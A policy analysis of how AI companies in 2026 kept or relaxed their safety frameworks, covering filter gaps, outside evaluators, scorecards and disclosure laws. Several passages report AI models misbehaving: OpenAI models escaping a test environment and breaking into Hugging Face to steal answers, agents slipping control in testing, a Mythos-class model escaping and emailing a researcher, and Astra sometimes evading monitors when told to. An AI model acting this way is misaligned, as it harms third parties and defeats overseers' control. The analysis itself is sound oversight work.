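The release dates cast doubt on Google's claim that its February 2026 update to Deep Think ran on an older model it had already evaluated. Gallagher points out that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and published evaluations of it, a week after the update. She infers that the update already ran on that model. If so, the public used the new model for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

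The inference is plausible, but since Google also reported additional safety evaluations, it may have tested on time and published late. Late publication is the smaller fault, but outsiders cannot tell which happened without dated results. A company could resolve this by stating in each report when it finished each test and on which model version.

In September, the Midas Project made a similar complaint about OpenAI. It said the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, but had not published them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

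Companies can also test less without breaking any promise, because many of their tests come just before release. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that Model 2, an internal system somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. The company had no plans to release the model, but some of the dangers its policy covers, such as sabotage of its research, arise inside the company. As companies keep more of their best models internal, tests tied to release will cover a smaller share of the risk, even if the policies' wording stays the same.

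### Eleven months without filters

In May 2025, as part of its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic began using filters that block answers likely to help someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that the filters had never run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which lasted until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, most of them could hold open-ended conversations, and together they produced about 133 million exchanges.

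The cause was a software setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the filters and the logging, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for. It wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to make a model misbehave.

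The Next Web does not report what first alerted Anthropic to the gap. The company received an outside tip in April, but it concerned a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a digital key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. They had access to Mythos Preview without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained that breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

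To find out whether anyone had exploited the longer gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

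This was a serious search, but it was weakest for red-teamers, because a malicious one's questions would have looked like part of the job and staff read only a sample of those conversations. If the 30 conversations they read came from the 378 that the model had flagged, and about 35 of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample would have missed all of them about 5 percent of the time. The sample therefore makes widespread abuse unlikely, but it could easily have missed one or two attackers.

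Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its February rating of the risk its models pose from "very low" to "low", because the February report had not considered the contractor platforms and, Anthropic wrote, finding one such gap made it more likely that others existed. In August it also raised its rating for misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

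Nothing suggests that Anthropic left the filters off to save money or time, so the episode is poor evidence of commercial pressure. It still had the effect of a large exemption that nobody had approved. Comparing versions of the policy would not have revealed it, and the February Risk Report would have falsely reassured a careful reader. A simple routine test could have caught it. Anthropic could regularly send a forbidden question through every route people use to reach its models and check that the filters block it. It could also publish the date and coverage of the latest check, which would give outsiders more information than a statement that the filters exist.

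Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this failure when few outsiders could have discovered it. Such disclosures also make companies harder to compare, because a company that looks for these gaps and reports them will appear less reliable than one that never looks.

### The model that OpenAI was not watching

In July 2026, two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

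California has asked a court to decide whether OpenAI claimed a safeguard that was not running. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during such tests. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed earlier signs of escape, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

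OpenAI said in August that its monitoring had focused on internal use of its leading models and on their training, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Some of its earlier statements were consistent with this. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI claimed to monitor all internal use of its coding product "using standard scaffolds", meaning the usual software around the model. A careful reader could have noticed that this left out other kinds of work. The lawsuit may show whether OpenAI's other assurances were as carefully limited.

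The breach also raised the question of whether OpenAI had already passed its highest threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that several specialists thought so. OpenAI did not answer directly but said it would publish a technical report after a review. Johnston noted that the models might not meet the threshold's definition, which requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". It was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough.

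### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August, two weeks after those questions, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

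The training that OpenAI had halted for two weeks was reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and being rewarded for good results. OpenAI held back its largest planned run of this kind for longer, until 28 August. Because the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face breach and covered other models besides Astra, it isn't clear evidence that the Critical threshold works. OpenAI might have paused after such an embarrassing incident even if it had no framework.

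The new monitoring takes a lot of computing power. One set of detectors checks a model's internal activity at every token, the small units in which it produces text, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is much less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power, but still a significant amount for a company short of it.

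On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen some answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In an assessment by experts, Astra also found and exploited new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

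OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning. It initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

### What the two frameworks required

OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 frameworks would have treated Astra differently.

| Question | 2023 text | 2025 text | What OpenAI did |
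|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as Critical? | Unaided attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects", or new attack strategies against well-protected targets from only a general goal | The same, except that the first test needs only "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Found that Astra met the 2025 definition |
| When may development continue? | When safeguards bring the risk down to high or lower; work that improves safety can go on | When OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard; they must also sufficiently minimize the risk during development | Paused work that fell short of its new controls and continued work that met them |
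| When may it release the model? | When safeguards bring the risk down to medium or lower | When OpenAI judges that safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Released it with limits on its strongest hacking abilities |

The 2025 definition of Critical is easier to meet, so on this point OpenAI had made its framework stricter. Astra might not have counted as Critical under the first test of 2023, since a model that can attack many well-protected systems may not be able to attack all software.

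It is hard to say whether Astra's safeguards would have brought it down to medium, the 2023 limit for release. A medium model could speed up an attacker's work but not produce serious attacks unaided. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of known tricks for getting round refusals, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get at least one answer with probability

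1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 percent.

That figure covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also filters conversations, watches for suspicious accounts and restricts access. The 2023 text accepted restricted access as a possible safeguard. But outsiders no longer had a grade to compare with the fixed limit OpenAI set in 2023.

The duty to halt development had become easier to satisfy. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI had to halt only until it had "specified" suitable safeguards. OpenAI cited an appendix for the High standard but none for the Critical standard, so it had to work out the Critical standard when Astra arrived. It announced stricter controls on the same day as its first warning and let some work continue under them. Someone who reads "halt further development" literally could call that a breach. OpenAI could reply that it had specified the new controls and stopped all work that didn't meet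 them. It also acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold, though the halt clause did not clearly require it to act that early.

OpenAI had hoped for more warning than it got with Astra. In a worked example from 2023, its staff predict six months ahead that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity, and the company stops training until safeguards are ready. With Astra, a few days passed between the first worrying results and OpenAI's announcement.

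The 2023 text also required "dependable evidence" that a critical model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless someone told it to. OpenAI had some evidence of this from a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests when its normal protections were off, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was therefore relying more on monitoring while one part of it was becoming less dependable.

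### The announced rewrite

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any model reached a Critical level, but it did not do so before Astra. On 18 August it announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release, which Constantin called a rewrite. On 1 September it rated Astra against the 2025 definition, and two days later it released the model under the existing framework.

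This was not quite a broken promise, because "expect" makes only a weak commitment. But the delay meant that OpenAI had to decide what a Critical model needed while it had one waiting for release, when commercial pressure is strongest. An update in 2025 could have set the standard before anyone knew which product that standard would hold back.

The duty to halt development is the first thing to check when comparing a new version with the 2025 text. OpenAI may well make the framework stricter by adding its new monitoring and security rules, and weaken the duty to halt in the same edit. The weaker wording could resemble that of the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its highest cybersecurity tier uses the 2025 definition of Critical almost word for word, but OpenAI says there that it may approve continued development when the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels".

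### Stricter than the text

Companies have also held models back when their frameworks did not clearly require it. Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models, the most capable it had. According to The Next Web, it did so after one escaped from a test environment and emailed a researcher. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

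Anthropic had removed its general commitment to pause nine months earlier. Its remaining commitments to delay depended on what it knew about its rivals, but the reason it gave for the November pause was about its own safeguards. That reasoning is closer to the 2023 policy than to the policy in force.

The pause is still narrower than the old promise, which covered training as well as release. A company that pauses general release can still train stronger models and use them internally, where the risks from automated research arise. In the essay that announced the pause, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

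Voluntary caution also can't replace a promise. Anthropic can end its pause whenever it likes, without a vote on its policy, a changelog entry or an explanation, so rivals can't count on the pause when they decide whether to slow down themselves. A promise matters most when a company would prefer not to keep it. Without one, the company may abandon its caution when a competitor releases something better.

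The pause is evidence of what Anthropic's leaders want, because it meant giving up revenue while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. If they had dropped the old commitment only to avoid ever having to stop, they would have had little reason to stop now. Other motives are possible. Amodei was asking for laws to slow the whole industry, and that request is more convincing from a company that has slowed down itself.

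A calculation with invented numbers shows how far such evidence goes. Suppose that a cautious company would hold back a worrying model 60 percent of the time and a careless one 10 percent of the time, and that an observer starts with even odds about which kind a company is. One costly pause moves the odds to 6 to 1 in favour of "cautious", a large change. The chance that the company holds back the next worrying model is then

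6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.1 ≈ 53 percent,

up from 35 percent before the pause. The observer can be fairly confident of the company's good intentions and still have little better than an even chance of seeing it stop next time. A written rule that companies kept four times out of five would protect the public better, whatever their intentions.

How seriously to take the November pause depends on how long it lasts and how much it harms Anthropic. Mowshowitz's test required an extended pause that seriously harmed Anthropic's interests, and a pause of a few weeks between planned releases would not meet it. Amodei wrote that he hopes to formalize Anthropic's voluntary steps over time. If the company wrote the pause into its policy, along with the safeguards required to end it, outsiders could check whether it resumed releases because those safeguards were ready.

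## What scorecards, outside reviewers and disclosure laws can detect

Outsiders can find a dropped promise by comparing published texts, but they can't find a misuse filter that someone forgot to switch on that way. They get more help from scorecards, reviewers to whom companies give inside access, staff who report breaches, and laws that require companies to publish and follow a framework.

### A grade that stayed the same

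The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by Max Tegmark, has graded AI companies since 2024. The summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks and governance. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, mainly from public documents, and sent each company a 34-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, weighting the indicators as they chose, and the institute published only the averages of their grades.

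The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", in some cases by making them depend on competitors. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". This fits Anthropic and OpenAI, but Meta's record is more mixed, because it removed the words "Stop development" but also widened the conditions that lead to its highest risk level. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the results, saying that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". None of the four frameworks contains such a plan, and OpenAI still commits not to release a model it rates High without safeguards it considers sufficient.

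Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, although it ended its general commitment to pause between those dates. Its safety framework received a B-, the highest grade of any company, ahead of OpenAI's C+, Google DeepMind's C and Meta's C-. The reviewers judged frameworks on how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The rewrite that removed Anthropic's pause commitment also added Risk Reports and external reviews, so the company could gain on some of these points while losing on others.

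Averaging hides even a large fall in one area. Suppose the six areas count equally and the panel had lowered Anthropic's framework grade by a full letter, from B- to C-. The company's overall score would have dropped by 1/6 of a point, from 2.66 to about 2.49, and its overall grade would still have been a C+, which runs from 2.3 to 2.7. Outsiders have to read the findings behind the grade to know whether a company has relaxed a particular criterion.

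The institute kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition. This makes editions easier to compare, but companies also know in advance which documents will earn credit. A company could write a good whistleblowing policy, describe it in the survey and still punish people who speak out, so the reviewers also looked at conduct. They found Meta's written policy reasonable but faulted the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise Meta.

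The institute campaigns for strong action against AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns, as Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group that criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Their views probably affect how harshly they grade, but anyone can check the finding about pause pledges against the frameworks. Axios carried a reply only from Mistral, a French company that received the lowest score. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers that publish their models' weights, even though their customers can add their own safety controls. The other four companies had defended their changes elsewhere. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful developers, and OpenAI cited marginal risk.

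### Sixteen companies and the White House

The index relies on expert judgement, but companies can also be scored by breaking their promises into yes-or-no questions. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments that 16 companies made to the American government in 2023 and 2024 into 30 criteria. They gave a company a point for each criterion it had publicly shown it met by the end of 2024.

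OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria, or 83 percent. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, met four. The average was 52 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34 percent on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with governments, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

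A zero could mean that a company had broken its promise or that it had published nothing about it, so a company could raise its score by describing what it already did. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The highest average, 92 percent for marking AI-generated images and sound, included companies that made neither and got the points automatically. The seven that did make them averaged 84 percent.

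Vague promises also made the scoring less reliable. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and criterion separately, and agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. But two people who each awarded points at random about half the time would agree on about 50 percent. The researchers therefore achieved only about half of the possible improvement on chance:

(75.6 − 50) / (100 − 50) ≈ 51 percent.

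They settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of commitments such as one to "empower" safety teams. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them.

This kind of scorecard can show that a company ignored a promise, but not that it relaxed one, because it scores every company once, against a single fixed list of criteria. An observer who adapted the method to safety frameworks would have to score each company's conduct against the old version of its framework as well as the current one.

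### How METR reviews Anthropic

Neither scorecard relies on confidential evidence about how a company reached a decision, but reviewers with inside access can ask for it. In a 2025 pilot review, METR received internal documents and written answers from Anthropic and interviewed key employees.

METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement and a shared online channel for questions. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. Their nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information or veto publication, but it did neither. A veto would have been hard to hide, because METR was free throughout to tell people that a review was under way.

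Inside access was most useful for examining a survey of 16 employees, which was Anthropic's main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. The public report stated the result, but METR could also read the questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that the lowest answer available on the crucial question was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would therefore have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five employees at first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but it did not do this with employees whose answers implied less risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it had only summaries of them.

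One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic had counted that as a "no". Because Anthropic planned to correct this, METR wrote a second version of its review that moved the criticism to an appendix. METR published both versions and recommended the original. The main part of the second version is milder, but its appendix shows that METR had prompted the correction.

### More access and more redactions

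From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR made a much deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions relied on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

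The number of redactions in a review is a poor measure of openness, because a company could avoid redactions by showing the reviewer nothing sensitive. Anthropic redacted nothing in the spring and a great deal in the autumn, even though METR saw more in the autumn.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliament's business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up rivals. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". On the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to publish the material, since faster progress by rivals could itself be dangerous. It is a weaker reason to refuse a confidential copy to a committee that doesn't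 build AI, although every extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

### Who chooses the reviewers

Anthropic also chooses who examines it. It has picked SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should not hold equity in the company. Under Anthropic's policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve external reviewers of Risk Reports, but Anthropic also set up the Trust. Anthropic can refuse an evaluator, too. In September, Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

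Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it had too few staff, lacked real independence, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

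The point about authority is the strongest. METR can publish a criticism, but it can't order Anthropic to delay a model or make it hand over a document. The point about independence needs some qualification, because METR's reviews of the February and August Risk Reports both reached conclusions that were inconvenient for Anthropic. But METR agreed both times that the risk was low, and an observer can't tell whether friendly ties softened its judgement or the risk really was low. A second reviewer with different ties, looking at the same evidence, would help settle the question.

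### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Outside testers used to examine mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It says such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The danger can also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and nobody can learn that by testing the model alone. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself. But the breach supports the argument, since OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

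An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by mid-October six METR staff had desks, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto over findings, but it may still require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides which material falls into them.

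OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI gives each assessor the resources it considers necessary for a particular assessment. METR, for example, will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. That run is important to check, but OpenAI and METR agreed on it beforehand, and a problem in a smaller run could go unnoticed.

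Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives six people four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but also gives it some control over evidence that documents seldom contain, such as an engineer's account of a rushed decision.

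Observers should record Altman's pledge as a separate promise and compare the "employee-level access" he promised with the access granted for each assessment. OpenAI calls the November agreements a first phase, so observers can tell from its later agreements whether it has narrowed the promise or is still working towards it.

Even full access may achieve little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators need enough resources and that their findings must influence a company's decisions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that results are hard to compare when evaluators use different methods, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But METR lacks bank examiners' legal powers, and Anthropic can ask it to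 leave. Amodei has proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators, which could remove that weakness if the law also protected their access.

### Staff who report breaches

Employees don't need an invitation to see a breach. Since its October 2024 rewrite, Anthropic's policy has provided for anonymous reports of non-compliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if a report concerns the officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

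Non-disparagement agreements can keep former employees from publicly criticising a company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had made departing staff sign lifelong agreements of this kind or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the agreements. Until then, outsiders who saw few former employees criticise OpenAI could have concluded that they were satisfied, when the agreements may have kept them quiet.

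The chance that someone reports a breach depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent,

but if 20 people know, it is only 18 percent. This is why it matters how many employees can read Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports. Real colleagues are not independent, since they talk to one another and share loyalties and financial interests, so the true chances may be lower. Staff can also report only what they notice. Nobody had approved the gap in Anthropic's biological filters on its contractor platforms, and it lasted eleven months.

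California has protected some of these employees since January 2026. Its law, SB 53, forbids AI developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform directors every quarter. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. It also leaves out contractors and most engineers.

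### What the laws require

SB 53 applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

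| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Publishing a framework | Compulsory | Compulsory | Signatories give it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where that helps to assess or reduce risks |
| Explaining changes | New text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | As in California | A changelog stating how and why the framework changed |
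| Following the framework | Compulsory | Compulsory | Part of what signatories agree to |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's duty to explain material changes should make quiet changes rarer, because a company that weakens a clause and calls the edit a clarification now takes a legal risk. However, the company makes the initial decision about whether a change is material, and the law requires a justification but no evidence, so "Our competitors are not doing this" might be enough.

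SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework. That could cover a claim that a safeguard is running when it isn't, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption would probably protect a company that didn't know about a gap, which could give companies a reason not to check closely.

Enforcement has barely begun. California would not say whether it was investigating The Midas Project's complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the conduct of AI agents and what the company told the public about controlling them. A court could rule on those claims without interpreting a disputed clause in a framework.

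The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is about 29 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million a day, and delaying a major release for a month could cost far more. A European fine of 3 percent of yearly turnover equals about 11 days of revenue (0.03 × 365), which is closer to the cost of a short delay. An American company may worry more about bad publicity and the release of internal documents in a lawsuit than about the fine.

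### Does punishing breaches reward vague promises?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to choose vague wording, because a promise to "take appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to "halt training". Let q be the chance that a company breaks a strict clause and F the total cost to it if an authority proves the breach. The strict clause then has an expected legal cost of up to q × F, while that of a vague clause is close to zero. Higher fines deter breaches more strongly, but they also give companies more reason to write vague clauses.

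The frameworks published since SB 53 took effect give this argument some support. In February 2026 Anthropic turned its strictest safeguards into recommendations, and in its 2026 revision Meta replaced "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations". But both companies also became more specific elsewhere. Anthropic firmly promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, and Meta published numerical examples of its hacking and biology thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

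The timing doesn't show that the law caused the vaguer passages. OpenAI replaced its fixed limit on risk with the phrase "sufficiently minimize" in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53. Competition alone could also explain all of these changes.

A better test is to compare two documents from the same company when only one is its official framework under the law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with SB 53, lets it continue if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. So OpenAI chose the softer wording for the document that a state can enforce. This is the best evidence for the argument, but it is one clause from one company, and OpenAI wrote the softer version a year later, so it might have changed its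 mind.

Anthropic separated its promises in a similar way. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Keeping two documents can help if a company would otherwise delete every ambitious promise to avoid being sued over it. But readers who know that the law requires companies to follow their frameworks may assume that the requirement covers the better-known voluntary policy. Observers should therefore record whether each promise appears in the document the law covers. A company that moves a promise from that document to a voluntary one has relaxed the promise, even though the words are still on its website.

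Lawmakers can reduce the incentive by setting the minimum content of a framework, so that a company can't avoid liability by saying less. SB 53 does this only in part. It lists topics that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use, but mostly lets a company describe its own approach to them in general terms. The European code is stricter, because signatories must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what models can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. That requirement would have ruled out a framework with no thresholds beyond the company's current models. It resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise about the next safety level, which the company later dropped.

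A company could still satisfy such a rule by setting a measurable threshold so high that no model will reach it for years. To prevent that, someone outside the company would need the power to reject a threshold and enough access to know where it should be. The EU's AI Office can assess frameworks and request information. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its commitments but can't demand stricter commitments.
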